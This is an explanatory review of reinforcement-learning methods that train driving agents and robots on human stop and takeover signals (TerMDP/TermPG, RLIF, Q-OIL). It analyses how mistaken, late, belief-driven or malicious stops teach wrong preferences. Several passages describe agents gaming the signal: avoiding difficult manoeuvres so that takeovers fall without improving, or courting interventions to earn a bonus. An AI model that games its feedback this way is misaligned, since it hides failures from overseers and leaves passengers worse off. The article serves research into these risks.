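# The risks of training AI agents on human stop signals

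## Stop signals and why learning from them can go wrong

A stop signal is a person's act of ending an AI agent's run, used as evidence of what that person wants. Suppose a passenger in a self-driving car dislikes how closely it follows the lorry ahead, puts up with it for a minute, and then presses the button that makes the car pull over. The car's software records the camera images, the steering commands and the moment the passenger pressed the button. The developer later uses thousands of such records to change how its cars drive. With luck, the cars learn to leave more room behind lorries. But perhaps the passenger pressed the button because they felt sick or had spotted a friend on the pavement. The record would look the same, so the cars would learn a lesson about lorries that the passenger never intended.

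Riders in Waymo's driverless taxis can use the company's app to ask the car to pull over, according to TechSpot. There are also cars that learn from a person's interruptions, though the clearest documented example carried a safety driver and no passenger.

Most of this work belongs to reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning. The *agent* is the system that acts, which here is the software that steers. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. *Reward* is a number, and *training* repeatedly adjusts the policy so that the agent collects as much reward as it can. An *episode* is one run from a starting point to an end.

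In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) put such an agent in a Renault Twizy, a two-seat electric car, on a 250-metre stretch of road. The agent received the view from one roof camera and the car's speed and steering angle, and chose a new speed and steering angle. Its reward was forward speed. When the car left its lane and could not recover, the safety driver took control, which ended the episode, and returned the car to the centre of the lane for another try. The agent had no map and was not told where the lane was, but it learned to follow the lane in a handful of episodes.

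A takeover could teach the agent that much because the training rule valued each action at its immediate reward plus 0.9 times the estimated value of the situation that followed, and counted that later value as zero if the episode had ended. If the car earns a reward of 1 at every step, an action after which it drives on indefinitely is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10, while an action that leads to a takeover is worth only 1 because the episode ends there. The takeover therefore lowers the action's value by 9 without any explicit penalty, and training moves the policy away from whatever came just before it.

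### Halting an agent and changing it

An *intervention* is any act by which a person halts or overrides an agent. Some interventions include a correction, as when a safety driver grabs the wheel and steers around a cyclist, which shows the agent what to do instead. A *stop* is an intervention without a correction, so it indicates only that the agent should not continue what it was doing.

Stops serve two purposes, halting the agent now and changing how it behaves later. For halting, the person's reason hardly matters, since a cut-off switch works equally well whether the danger is real or imagined. Halting can do harm, as when a car stands still in traffic, but the harm is limited to that occasion. For changing later behavior, the reason matters a great deal, because a trained agent applies what it learned from one person's stop on other roads and to other people. The risks of learning from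 stops come from this later use, so a company could avoid all of them by keeping every stop button in place and training on none of the presses.

Debugging is an older practice that falls between the two. Engineers collect cases where a person had to step in, then find and fix what failed. Waymo (2021) described a similar process in Phoenix, where its staff reviewed riders' comments on pick-ups, routes and smoothness and used them to improve the service. A person reviewing a complaint can decide that it was about the weather rather than the service.

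Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) argued in *LaND* that a robot should learn directly from stops, without a developer working out the fix. Finding failures, they said, is much the same job for every developer, but fixing a learned component is slow, expensive trial and error. Learning directly from stops saves a great deal of labour, but it also removes the step at which a person would have asked why the stop happened.

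### Which systems receive stop signals

Kahn and colleagues trained a small wheeled robot to drive on residential sidewalks. A person followed it with a remote control and halted it when it hit an obstacle, rolled into the street or turned into a driveway, or was about to. The data covered 17.4 km and about six hours, with 1,926 halts, or about one every nine metres. They used this data to train a neural network that took the current camera image and a planned series of steering commands and estimated, for each step, how likely the person was to have halted the robot. The robot then chose the series with the lowest total of these estimates. Their formula can also include a desired direction of travel, but the test routes had no junctions, so they set its weight to zero, which left avoiding halts as the robot's only objective. The robot controlled only its heading, so it could not avoid halts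 by standing still.

Robot arms have learned in a similar way. In *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023), a human operator watched a real arm attempt an insertion task and intervened with a 3D mouse. The step just before each intervention received a reward of −1, and every other step received 0. The researchers wrote no reward for the task itself, although the training data in this method can also include demonstrations and the operator's corrective movements.

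There is less evidence from cars on public roads, but two papers propose ways to train on takeovers. *TakeAD* (2025) refines a driving policy, already trained to imitate experts, on moments when an expert took over. It calls using such data an unexplored challenge, which can be true only for that type of policy, because Kendall and colleagues had used takeovers in training seven years earlier. *DRARL* (2025) starts from the seconds of driving before a takeover, looks for a reason in the movements of surrounding road users, and trains the agent in a simulated version of the scene. If the method finds no reason, it classes the takeover as "casual" and discards it.

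Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, is the commercial product that comes closest to learning from human stop signals. In the release notes for an April 2026 version, reprinted in TeslaMagz's *V14.3.2 (2026.2.9.8)* (2026), Tesla asks drivers to "Help Tesla improve Self-Driving" by choosing a reason after they take over. In the same notes, it credits better handling of traffic lights to reinforcement learning on hard examples from customers' cars. Tesla does not connect the drivers' reasons to that training, and it could use them for ordinary debugging. In May 2026 Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on ‘Full Self-Driving’* reported that the prompt stayed on the screen until the driver tapped Preference, Discomfort, Navigation or Critical, or recorded a voice note. Electrek took the purpose to be a cleaner training signal, which is a reasonable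 guess, but the article quotes no Tesla statement confirming it.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2022), a paper for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, gives the widest list of settings for learning from stops. It lists passengers in autonomous vehicles, users of recommender systems, employees who end their contracts, and operators of factories and data-centre cooling plants. The paper also gives learning from stops a general mathematical form, in which a stop becomes more likely as a person's discomfort builds up. It mentions the settings only as motivation, and its experiments used a driving game and simplified versions of Atari games, so it proposes the approach for recommender systems and plant operators without training a system for either.

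Coding assistants and chatbots produce the same kind of record when a developer interrupts an edit or a user closes a conversation. Companies may keep these records without training on them, since logs of abandoned sessions are also useful for billing and finding crashes. The signal is also less clear than a driver taking the wheel, because people leave a chatbot both when it annoys them and when it has answered their question.

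### Why designers want the signal

Stop signals cost almost nothing to collect. A company that tests a vehicle or a delivery robot already pays someone to watch it and step in, and the machine already logs its sensor and control data. Kahn and colleagues said their method added no cost beyond that safety monitor, and contrasted this with the expense of labelling images by hand.

If an agent learns from stops, the designer also doesn't have to define good behaviour. The usual way to reward a car for lane-keeping requires somebody to define the lane, measure the car's distance from its centre and decide how much each deviation matters. Kendall and colleagues objected that such a system is only as good as the intuition behind the formula. Comfort is even harder to define. Tennenholtz and colleagues' main argument is that where people's preferences and constraints are central, a reward function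 that captures them may be very complex, so the agent should infer them from when people stop it.

Recognizing a mistake also takes less skill than correcting it. Most people can tell that a robot is about to drop something, but far fewer could guide its arm through the correct movement. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. An agent that copied the driver would learn to brake hard at the last moment, whereas one that treats the intervention as a penalty for what preceded it can learn to avoid that position altogether, and may end up better than its supervisor. In their tests, the penalty-based method did on average two to three times as well as the best method that imitates the supervisor's corrections, and the gap was wider when the supervisor was less competent.

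These are good reasons, and the results are real, but they rest on assumptions about the person with the button. Luo and colleagues explicitly assume that people are more likely to intervene when the agent has acted badly, though people need not act well when they intervene. Kahn and colleagues assume that a robot that avoids halts will thereby have done the task. Both assumptions hold up well when a researcher holds the remote control and has three agreed grounds for pressing it, but a member of the public has not agreed to any such grounds.

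### The 2022 warning and three ways to fail

Tennenholtz and colleagues raised the danger themselves, in one paragraph near the end of their paper. They wrote that people's stops, "if not carefully controlled", may do harm when an agent learns "incorrect or biased preferences" from them or when people behave adversarially "in order to mislead an agent". They described their work as initial research and encouraged people to be cautious in real-world applications and to think carefully about "the possible effects of model errors", particularly where an application affects humans.

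No experiment supports the paragraph's warning. In the study, five human supervisors watched recorded driving from agents of varying quality and stopped it in situations of "continual discomfort", a phrase the researchers left vague on purpose so that the stops would vary. The researchers used the resulting 512 stops to build a model that imitated a human supervisor during training. None of the tests in the main text includes a supervisor who stops the agent out of prejudice or to deceive it. The researchers did test one kind of model error, a wrong guess at how long a passenger remembers the agent's mistakes, and judged its effect on performance to be small. The warning is therefore a sensible inference by people who knew the method well, and it should be treated as such until other evidence supports it.

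An agent can misinterpret stops made by honest people. When Kendall and colleagues trained a car on 250 metres of road, the safety driver sometimes had to end an episode because another motorist wanted to get past. They gave the driver an "undo" command, which deleted the episode and restored the policy to its earlier state. This works when the driver knows what the agent is learning and cares whether it learns correctly. Tesla's prompt depends on similar knowledge and care from paying customers, but several of them told Electrek that they tap an option at random to clear the screen. An agent can also interpret a stop correctly and still learn something it should not, for example when a passenger stops the car because they dislike the neighbourhood.

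The warning also covers people who deliberately send false stops. This is a form of *poisoning*, which means giving a learning system false data or feedback to change what it learns. A network like the one in the sidewalk robot learns to predict when somebody will press the button but has no information about why, so a malicious press affects its training as much as a sincere one. Failing to press the button can also mislead a system. The scheme of Luo and colleagues gives every step without an intervention the better of two marks, so someone who watches bad behaviour and doesn't intervene has in effect approved it.

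A third failure, which is not in the warning, is that the agent may learn to avoid the stop without removing its cause. Kendall and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that a car rewarded for distance covered before a takeover may choose to skip difficult manoeuvres, such as the right turn in Britain, which crosses oncoming traffic. Such a car has fewer takeovers but is no better at turning right. Tennenholtz and colleagues, by contrast, stressed that avoiding termination and maximising reward only seem to conflict and "are, in fact, aligned", since an agent that survives longer has more time to collect reward.

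This is correct as a statement about the agent's score, but it leaves open whether the passenger is any better off. In the model, the chance of a stop depends only on accumulated discomfort, so an agent can make stops rarer only by causing less discomfort. Outside the model, stops may also become rarer because a passenger doesn't notice what the car is doing or finds the button hard to reach. The difference matters for safeguards. A developer can try to filter out mistaken and malicious stops before training, but filtering won't correct an agent that has learned, from stops that were all sincere and justified, to avoid the right turn.

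## How an agent infers preferences from being stopped

A log of a passenger's stops doesn't show which of the car's actions the passenger minded. A system that learns from it needs a rule for dividing the blame among those actions, and systems with different rules can draw different conclusions from the same log. Tennenholtz and colleagues give the most fully worked-out rule in their termination Markov decision process (TerMDP) model. Luo and colleagues use a much simpler rule, assigning the blame to the step just before the person intervened.

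The usual mathematical description of a reinforcement-learning problem is a Markov decision process, in which the odds of each new situation depend only on the current situation and the agent's action. But a person's annoyance also depends on what happened earlier. A passenger who has sat through four needless lane changes is closer to pressing the button than one who has sat through none, even if the car is in the same place on the road. The TerMDP therefore adds a person whose chance of stopping the agent depends on the whole run so far.

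### Hidden costs and tolerance

In the model, every combination of a situation and an action has a hidden cost *c*, which is how much it annoys or alarms the person. The costs add up as the run goes on. The person also has a tolerance *b* (Tennenholtz and colleagues call it the bias term), and the chance of a stop at step *h* is

P(stop at step *h*) = ρ(*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₕ − *b*), where ρ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

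The function ρ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The probability is 50% when the accumulated cost equals the tolerance, lower when the cost is below the tolerance, and higher when the cost is above it.

Suppose a passenger in a driving game dislikes hitting coins. Each coin hit adds a penalty of 1, nothing else adds a penalty, and the tolerance is 4. With no coins hit, the chance of a stop at each step is ρ(−4), or 1.8%. It rises to 11.9% after two coins, 50% after four, and 88.1% after six.

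These are chances per step, so they compound. Even if the car never touches a coin, there is a 42% chance that this passenger will stop it within the first 30 steps. With a tolerance of 6, the value in the paper's experiments, that chance is about 7%. Allowing for stops that have nothing to do with the agent's behaviour is one of the model's better features, because it makes a single stop only weak evidence that the agent did something wrong.

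The model also allows negative costs, so a stretch of good driving can cancel out earlier mistakes. Costs are added together and can't interact, so four small irritations with a cost of 1 each count as much as one fright with a cost of 4. A hard brake has the same cost whether or not the car has just braked hard twice, unless the description of the situation includes the earlier braking. Tennenholtz and colleagues name the lack of interaction as a main limitation and acknowledge that a sum may not capture what people prefer.

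### Working back from stops to costs

The agent observes only whether the person stopped it. To estimate the costs, the system looks for the values that would have made the observed pattern of stops and non-stops most likely. Writing *p* for the chance of a stop that a given set of costs implies at a given step, it maximizes

(sum of log(1 − *p*) over all steps without a stop) + (sum of log *p* over all steps with a stop) − λ‖*c*‖².

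The last term is a small penalty on large costs, which keeps the system from explaining a handful of stops with enormous numbers.

The first sum is easy to overlook, but it contains most of the data. When a person could press the button and doesn't, that is also evidence. Suppose the passenger with a tolerance of 4 is in a car that has just hit its fourth coin, drives on for three steps, and is stopped at the next one. The agent has to infer whether the penalty for each coin is 1 or only a half.

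If a coin costs 1, the chance of a stop at each of these steps is 50%, and the chance of three steps in a row without one is 12.5%. If a coin costs a half, those chances are 11.9% and 68%. The three steps without a stop therefore favour the lower cost by about 5.5 to 1, while the stop favours the higher cost by about 4.2 to 1. Together, the four steps slightly favour the lower cost, but a system that counted only the stop would have inferred the higher one.

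Counting non-stops makes much better use of the data. But the calculation above treats every non-stop as mild approval, including the long series produced by a passenger who has fallen asleep.

### How much data it takes

Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the right costs in the end, provided that the person really does stop according to the formula. Leaving out constants and logarithmic terms, their bound is

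|estimated cost − true cost| ≤ √(κ · *S* · *A* · *H* · *L*³ / *n*).

Here *n* is the number of times the agent has taken that action in that situation at that point in a run. *S* and *A* are the numbers of possible situations and actions, *H* is the maximum length of a run, and *L* is a known limit on the overall size of the costs. The error shrinks with the square root of *n*, so *n* must quadruple to halve the error.

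The bound applies to each situation and action separately. Earlier methods could not provide this because they received one verdict at the end of each run. Here, letting the agent continue also counts as an answer, so the person gives one after every step, and the system can compare the chance of a stop just before an action with the chance just after it.

The factor κ measures how hard the person's stops are to interpret. It is 1 divided by the slope of the logistic curve at the flattest point that any run can reach. An extra coin changes the chance of a stop most where the curve is steep. Going from four coins to five raises the chance from 50% to 73%, while the first coin raises it only from 1.8% to 4.7%, and the seventh from 88% to 95%. People who almost never stop the agent are therefore hard to learn from, and so are people who almost always stop it.

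The minimum value of κ is 4. If the agent can complete a run without any cost, κ is at least 57 for a passenger with a tolerance of 4 and at least 405 for one with a tolerance of 6, and the number of visits needed for the same guarantee rises in proportion. A developer would want a patient passenger and a car that already drives fairly well, but both leave the learner with little information.

A second theorem limits how much reward the agent loses while it is still learning. The total loss grows no faster than the square root of the number of runs, so the average loss per run goes to zero. But the bound also grows with the length of a run, *H*, to the power 4.25, so doubling *H* multiplies the bound by about 19. The theorem is best read as proof that the problem can be solved, and it is little help in estimating how many passengers a real company would have to inconvenience.

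Neither theorem establishes whether the costs are good ones. The "true cost" is whatever makes this person press the button, so if they press it because of a mistaken belief about the car's brakes, more data will make the estimate reflect that mistake more closely.

### TermPG: the version that runs

The theorems apply when the agent faces a finite list of situations and visits each one many times. A car with a camera almost never gets the same image twice. For such cases Tennenholtz and colleagues built Termination Policy Gradient, or TermPG, which replaces the list of costs with neural networks. (A policy gradient method adjusts the policy directly, making actions that led to more reward more likely.)

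In each cycle of TermPG, the agent first drives several runs with its current policy. The system then cuts each run into overlapping windows of, say, 30 steps and labels each window by whether the person stopped the agent at the end of it. A run that the person stopped at step 50 gives 49 windows labelled "no stop" and one, covering steps 21 to 50, labelled "stop". Using 30-step windows assumes that the person forgets anything that happened more than 30 steps ago.

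Next, the system trains three cost networks on these windows. Each network assigns a cost to every step in a window, adds up the costs, subtracts a learned tolerance, and applies the logistic function to the result to predict whether the window ended in a stop. Each network trains on a different random sample of the runs, so their outputs tend to be similar for situations that are common in the data and to differ for rare ones.

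For each step, the agent then uses the lowest of the three estimates. If the networks estimate the cost of a manoeuvre at 0.2, 0.9 and 1.1, it uses 0.2. Researchers call this optimism. It helps because an agent that underestimates a cost will try the manoeuvre, get stopped, and collect data that corrects the estimate, while an agent that overestimates the cost will avoid the manoeuvre and never get that data. Optimism therefore gives some protection against a few mistaken stops making the agent avoid a manoeuvre permanently. The drawback is that the agent learns what people can't stand by doing it to them, which is harmless in a video game but much less so with a passenger on board.

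Finally, the agent receives the accumulated cost as an extra input, alongside the picture of the road. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that an agent given this total and the current situation can do as well as one that remembers everything. The total also determines how much the agent values future rewards. Kendall and colleagues' car multiplied later rewards by a fixed 0.9 at every step, but TermPG multiplies them by the estimated chance that the person will let the run continue.

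In the coin example, suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 per step, hits no further coins, and faces a passenger with a tolerance of 4 who never forgets. Its expected total reward is 1/0.018, or about 56, with no coins on the record. It falls to 21 after one coin, 8.4 after two and 2 after four. The first coin reduces the expected reward by more than 60%, even though hitting it carries no penalty and nobody has told the agent that coins are bad.

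### What the experiments measured

Tennenholtz and colleagues tested TermPG mainly on Backseat Driver, a game they wrote for the purpose. The agent drives along an endless five-lane road and can move left, move right or stay in its lane. At each step it earns a reward of 0.1 for every car on the screen behind it, so it earns more by overtaking. A collision ends the run.

In the first test, the supervisor was a program that gave each coin a penalty of 1, with a tolerance of 6 and a memory of 30 decisions. To decide when to stop the agent, the program used the same logistic formula that TermPG uses to interpret stops, which makes this a best case for the method.

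In the second test, the model of the five human supervisors, a classifier that predicts when they would stop a run, acted as an artificial passenger. To produce driving for the supervisors to watch, the researchers trained an agent without any stops and saved copies of it at different stages, which gave them more than 5,000 recorded runs. The supervisors often stopped a run when the car switched back and forth between lanes for no apparent reason. The researchers report that the model predicted stops best with a memory of 35 steps, but they give no figure for how well it predicted them. They also pooled all five supervisors into one model, so it does not capture any disagreement between them.

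The table gives the average game reward over five training runs, with standard deviations.

| Training method | Coin-hating program | Model of human supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, ignoring stops | 5.3 ± 0.8 | 4.9 ± 1.5 |
| Ordinary training, with memory of the run | 3.4 ± 0.2 | 5.0 ± 1.8 |
| Ordinary training, fixed penalty for each stop | 5.9 ± 1.4 | 7.4 ± 1.7 |
| TermPG | 8.7 ± 1.4 | 8.3 ± 1.3 |
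| TermPG, estimated cost also subtracted from reward | 6.0 ± 0.8 | 11.8 ± 1.5 |
| TermPG without optimism | 7.8 ± 1.3 | 8.8 ± 1.2 |
| TermPG without the survival discount | 6.9 ± 0.6 | 5.9 ± 0.7 |

TermPG clearly beats ordinary training in the coin test, with a reward of 8.7 against 5.9 for the best ordinary method. That is an improvement of 47%, although the researchers write that the reward doubled. In the human test, plain TermPG beats a simple fixed penalty by only 12%, which is well within the spread between training runs. The version that subtracts the estimated cost from the reward does much better, at 11.8, although the researchers describe the effect of such penalties in this test as small.

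The results for individual components are mixed too. Removing the survival discount worsened performance in both tests. Removing optimism worsened it in the coin test but slightly raised the score in the human test, even though the researchers call both components essential. The best version of TermPG beat the best ordinary method on all four simplified Atari games with artificial dislikes, such as a paddle staying too close to the edge of the screen. Training took 67% longer on average.

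A larger problem is that the score measures game reward, which the agent collects by overtaking cars and not getting stopped. A high score in the human test shows that the agent learned to drive in a way the artificial passenger accepts, but not that it learned what the five supervisors wanted.

The researchers offer some more direct evidence, a plot of the gap between the estimated and true costs, which narrows quickly in both tests. This is convincing in the coin test, because the researchers set the true cost themselves. In the human test, nobody knows how much a needless lane change bothered each supervisor, and the paper doesn't explain what it used as the true cost. The most likely candidate is the classifier's own costs, in which case the plot shows one model recovering another model's costs. A better check would have been to let the same five people watch the trained agent and see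 whether they stopped it less often, but the paper doesn't report doing this.

### RLIF: penalizing the step before

In RLIF, the method of Luo and colleagues, the only reward is the −1 for the step just before an intervention, so an agent that maximizes reward minimizes interventions. The method uses no hidden costs.

The penalty for an intervention also lowers the value of earlier steps, because each action's value includes later rewards, discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step. If an approach always ends in an intervention, the step just before the intervention has a value of −1, a step ten moves earlier about −0.90, and a step fifty moves earlier about −0.61. The agent can therefore learn to avoid the whole approach. But RLIF has no equivalent of tolerance or of a background rate of stops. It can average out an unexplained intervention only if the agent returns to the same kind of situation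 often enough without one.

The method depends on an assumption about when people intervene, which Luo and colleagues write as a formula. Their simulated supervisor compares the agent's action with the one the supervisor would have taken. If the agent's action is worse by more than a margin δ, the supervisor intervenes with probability β, typically 95%. Otherwise it intervenes with probability 1 − β, typically 5%. The supervisor's judgement of what counts as worse is separate from its skill, so the simulation can include someone who drives badly but can recognise good driving.

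Under this assumption, the researchers prove that the trained agent will drive about as well as the supervisor or the standard the supervisor judges by, whichever is better. The remaining gap grows with δ, since a supervisor who tolerates larger mistakes leaves more of them uncorrected.

Another experiment used a supervisor that intervened at random, to test how much the timing of interventions matters. The table shows the scores, averaged over three levels of supervisor skill. For the pen task, the score is the success rate. For the other two tasks, a score of 100 matches a reference expert.

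| Simulated task | Interventions based on judgement | Random interventions | Imitating demonstrations only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand turning a pen | 78 | 35 | 54 |
| Two-legged walker | 104 | 67 | 44 |
| One-legged hopper | 109 | 91 | 65 |

On the pen task, random interventions left the agent worse off than if it had only copied demonstrations. They did little damage on the hopper task, probably because RLIF also trains on whatever the supervisor does after taking over, and a skilled supervisor's movements are useful whenever they come. The walker results fit this explanation. With the most skilled supervisor, random timing barely hurt the agent's performance (107 against 109), but with the least skilled it hurt performance severely (19 against 103). The comparison with the least skilled supervisor is more relevant to stop buttons, because a bare stop provides no movements to learn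 from.

Another test varied the supervisor's judgement but kept its skill fixed. With the least skilled supervisor on the walker task, the agent scored 103 when the supervisor's judgement was excellent, 67 when it was mediocre and 34 when it was poor. This is the clearest evidence so far that an agent learns the wrong behaviour from mistaken interventions. However, the supervisor's mistakes came from an inaccurate value estimate, and real people's mistakes may follow a different pattern.

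In the test with a real robot arm and a human operator, RLIF took about 20 minutes to learn to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 mm, and it succeeded in all 20 test trials. On a second task, unfolding a cloth, it succeeded 95% of the time. The operator stepped in when the arm seemed to be doing badly, as the method assumes.

### What newer methods changed

One complaint about these methods is that they learn too little from each intervention. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) applies each correction to several predicted future steps. The system predicts where the agent will be over the next ten steps, about one second of driving, and draws the path on the supervisor's screen. If the path leads into another car, the supervisor takes over before a collision can happen. The system then assumes that the supervisor would also prefer the same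 correction at each of the next *L* predicted positions. It trains the policy to make that correction more likely than the agent's original action at all of them.

A small *L* leaves out many of the dangerous positions the agent is likely to reach, but a large *L* includes positions where the correction no longer makes sense, since steering left may be right now and wrong half a second later. Cai and colleagues prove a bound with one error term for each problem, and the best value of *L* in their driving simulator was 4. With a real person supervising, their agent reached a 76% success rate after 10,000 steps, compared with 46% for the best competing method.

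Because of this design, a mistaken intervention also counts several times over. The researchers assume that the supervisor always knows the best correction, though they acknowledge that real people don't. The method also wouldn't work with a plain stop button, because it needs a record of what the person did instead. In tests with a simulated supervisor, replacing the corrections with random actions reduced the success rate from 81% to 45%.

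Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, re-examined when people intervene. Eight people supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks while it was learning, over about 200,000 recorded steps. The robot's actions were about as good when people took over as at other moments, although the assumption behind RLIF implies that they should have been noticeably worse. People tended to take over when the robot had made little progress over the preceding steps or had gone backwards.

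This result supports the TerMDP, in which annoyance builds up over time, more than a rule based on a single action. A TerMDP could represent impatience by adding a little annoyance for each wasted step. However, according to the paper, participants intervened when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If they were instructed to do this, the finding partly reflects those instructions. All eight were also familiar with operating robots remotely, which most passengers are not.

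People's corrections were also poor. The researchers estimated that after a typical corrective action, the robot would need about three times as many steps to finish as after the best available action, and in 30% of takeovers the robot ended up further from its goal than before. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore use corrections as hints about what to try. Their method, Q-OIL, gives an ordinary reward for completing the task and a small bonus for the steps during which the person is in control.

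An agent that gets a bonus for interventions may learn to get into trouble so that somebody takes over. Q-OIL prevents this with two estimates of future reward. One includes the bonus and guides the agent's choice of action. The other leaves it out, and the system uses only this one to value what comes later, so the bonus can't raise the value of the steps that led up to the intervention. When the researchers merged the two estimates, performance got worse as they increased the bonus.

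In a comparison with four human supervisors on two simulated tasks, Q-OIL did best and RLIF failed to learn within the allotted 8,000 to 12,000 steps. This doesn't refute Luo and colleagues' results with the peg and the cloth, because the tasks and setup were different, but it suggests that the success of such methods depends a good deal on who is supervising and how.

Teegavarapu and colleagues also tested their account of stalled progress on interventions it was not fitted to. It predicted 61% of the steps at which people intervened, compared with 45% for the rule based on single bad actions. But people intervened at only 17.5% of the steps where it predicted they would, compared with 11% for the single-action rule and 8% for random guessing. Most of what determines when a person steps in remains unexplained, even with a full record of what the robot was doing and cooperative people who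 had nothing else to attend to.

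## Why a well-meant stop can teach the wrong preference

In the TerMDP, how likely a passenger is to press the button depends only on what the car has done so far and the passenger's fixed tolerance. Real passengers press late, misjudge what the car can do and take over because they are in a hurry, and their habits change with practice. Any of these can teach the agent a preference that the passenger doesn't have, even if the passenger is honest, wants a good ride and uses the button exactly as the developer intended.

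### Stops that come late or early

An agent keeps acting while a person notices a problem, decides that it is serious and reaches for the stop button. *Many causes for disengagement from highly automated driving*, an article from the German vehicle-inspection company DEKRA, reports that drivers need between 2.8 and about 40 seconds to take over, depending on what they were doing, the type of warning and what the researchers counted as a safe takeover. Pressing a stop button should be quicker than regaining control of a moving car, but a passenger gets no warning. DEKRA notes that most takeovers on real roads also seem to happen without a warning, although most studies include one.

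Suppose a car cuts in front of a lorry and immediately eases off to restore the gap, and the passenger presses the button 1.5 seconds after the cut-in. If the car makes ten decisions a second, it has taken 15 steps by then. RLIF penalizes the last of these, when the car was already doing the right thing. The cut-in also loses about 0.87 in value after discounting, so an agent that has this experience often enough will learn not to cut in. But it may also learn that easing off in this position leads to a penalty. If it has never tried anything else there, holding its speed will look better, even though the passenger would have pressed the button whatever the car did at that point.

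The TerMDP assigns part of the cost of a stop to everything the car did before it, so it can tell the two actions apart if the car sometimes cuts in without easing off. If the car always does both, the data can't separate them, and the model's penalty on large costs favours an even split. Two costs of 1 explain the stops as well as a single cost of 2, but incur half the penalty because the costs are squared. The agent would then learn that people mind a car easing off as much as they mind it cutting in.

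People also press stop before the system has done what they are worried about. For *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), Nordhoff and De Winter interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and the test version of Full Self-Driving about when and why they switch the system off. Some drivers took over before the car had carried out a manoeuvre because they didn't trust it to succeed. One driver was sometimes "just not willing to find out" whether the car would comfortably manage a left turn through a gap in oncoming traffic. The researchers point out that some of these takeovers may have been unnecessary, since nobody knows what the car would have done. A system that learns from them lowers the value of the approach to the turn, even though the driver may have objected only to the turn itself, which the car never made.

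### Stops based on a false belief

That driver was acting on a prediction. In the TerMDP, the hidden costs depend on what the agent does, but people also react to what they expect it to do next. That expectation depends on how capable they think the agent is and how they think the world works. Two recent experiments changed these beliefs and measured the effect on people's feedback.

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) studied beliefs about capability in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a system on people's judgements, usually about which of two outputs is better.) One group watched a video of a simulated car that obeyed the traffic laws and overtook safely, a second saw the car drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in a pair showed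 legal driving along the same route, but one was faster and left less room for error. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks. The researchers compared 46 from each group and used only the answers that people gave with extreme confidence.

People who had seen the crashes preferred the cautious clips more than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. In random pairs with one person from each group, the person who saw the crashes would be the more cautious one 31 percentage points more often than the other person would. The group without a video did not differ significantly from either of the others. Participants only compared clips and never stopped a car, so the study supports the modest claim that one video about a car's ability can change how people judge legal driving.

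Dandekar and colleagues measured how much a wrong belief could hurt an agent's performance by training one in a small grid with a goal and two cliff squares. A simulated person compared routes, assuming that the agent would make a certain share of its moves at random. When the agent made no random moves and the person knew this, the agent scored an average of 7.9. When the person wrongly assumed that 30% of its moves would be random, the agent scored 1.7. An accurate belief was usually best, but an agent with 10% random moves did better with a person who assumed none (3.1) than with one who assumed the correct figure (1.5).

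They also proved a limit on the damage for a simplified case. If a person misjudges the value of one action by δ, the agent loses at most δ / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, because it loses at most δ on each visit to that situation and the discounted visits add up to at most 1 / (1 − γ). With the factor of 0.9 that Kendall and colleagues used for their car, the loss could reach ten times the misjudgement.

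Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, studied beliefs about how the world works in an experiment that included a form of stopping. They asked 211 people, most of them students, to help a cartoon elf plan a route to a cookie across a grid with holes. They told some participants, chosen at random, that the ground was stable and the edges were safe, and told the others that the tiles were slippery and sloped towards the drop. Everyone had the same goal, and nobody saw the elf walk, so participants couldn't learn from watching it. Participants then gave feedback in three ways: choosing between two routes, dragging a route into a new shape, and interrupting a route with obstacles, which made the elf replan from that point.

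The instructions shifted people's feedback by about one standard deviation. Participants' estimates of how likely the elf was to slip accounted for 0.59 standard deviations of that shift on maps that looked grassy and 0.33 on maps that looked icy. The researchers found no sign that the effect was weaker for interruptions than for other kinds of feedback. Some of the remaining shift may come from people doing what they thought the researchers wanted, although the instructions only described the ground and didn't recommend a route. The two descriptions were also much further apart than most real disagreements about a car's brakes, and the researchers trained no agent on the feedback. But the experiment changed only people's beliefs and kept their goal the same, so it is good evidence that interruptions reflect both beliefs and goals. A system that assumes everyone understands the ground correctly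 would conclude from the wary group's interruptions that people like long routes.

Watching the agent could correct a person's false belief that a manoeuvre is unsafe, but as Shaheen and colleagues point out, a cautious person may stop the agent before it can complete the manoeuvre safely. The optimism in TermPG doesn't solve this problem, because when the agent tries the manoeuvre again, the person stops it for the same reason, and the estimated cost goes up.

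### Takeovers with outside causes

Many of the reasons that Nordhoff and De Winter collected had little to do with how well the car was driving. People took over because they were tired and didn't want to monitor the car, because the trip was short, or because they enjoy driving on mountain roads. One driver would turn Autopilot off at traffic lights, when first in line with a clear junction, for the fun of accelerating hard. Others switched it off by accident, by applying the wrong amount of force to the steering wheel. Sometimes drivers took over because a passenger was uncomfortable. The researchers recruited through online Tesla communities, and 91% of the interviewees were men, so the interviews show that these reasons exist but not how common they are. Some answers describe trips on which the driver never switched the system on.

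Such takeovers do little harm if they are equally likely everywhere, because they raise the TerMDP's background chance of a stop without changing the costs. They can teach the wrong preference when their outside cause coincides with something the agent can see. For example, a driver with a tolerance of 4 might normally have a 1.8% chance of taking over at each step, but an 11.9% chance on mountain roads because they enjoy driving those themselves. The model has no term for enjoyment, so the difference is attributed to mountain roads having a cost of 2, as much as hitting two coins in the earlier example. A car that could choose its own route would then avoid the roads this driver likes best.

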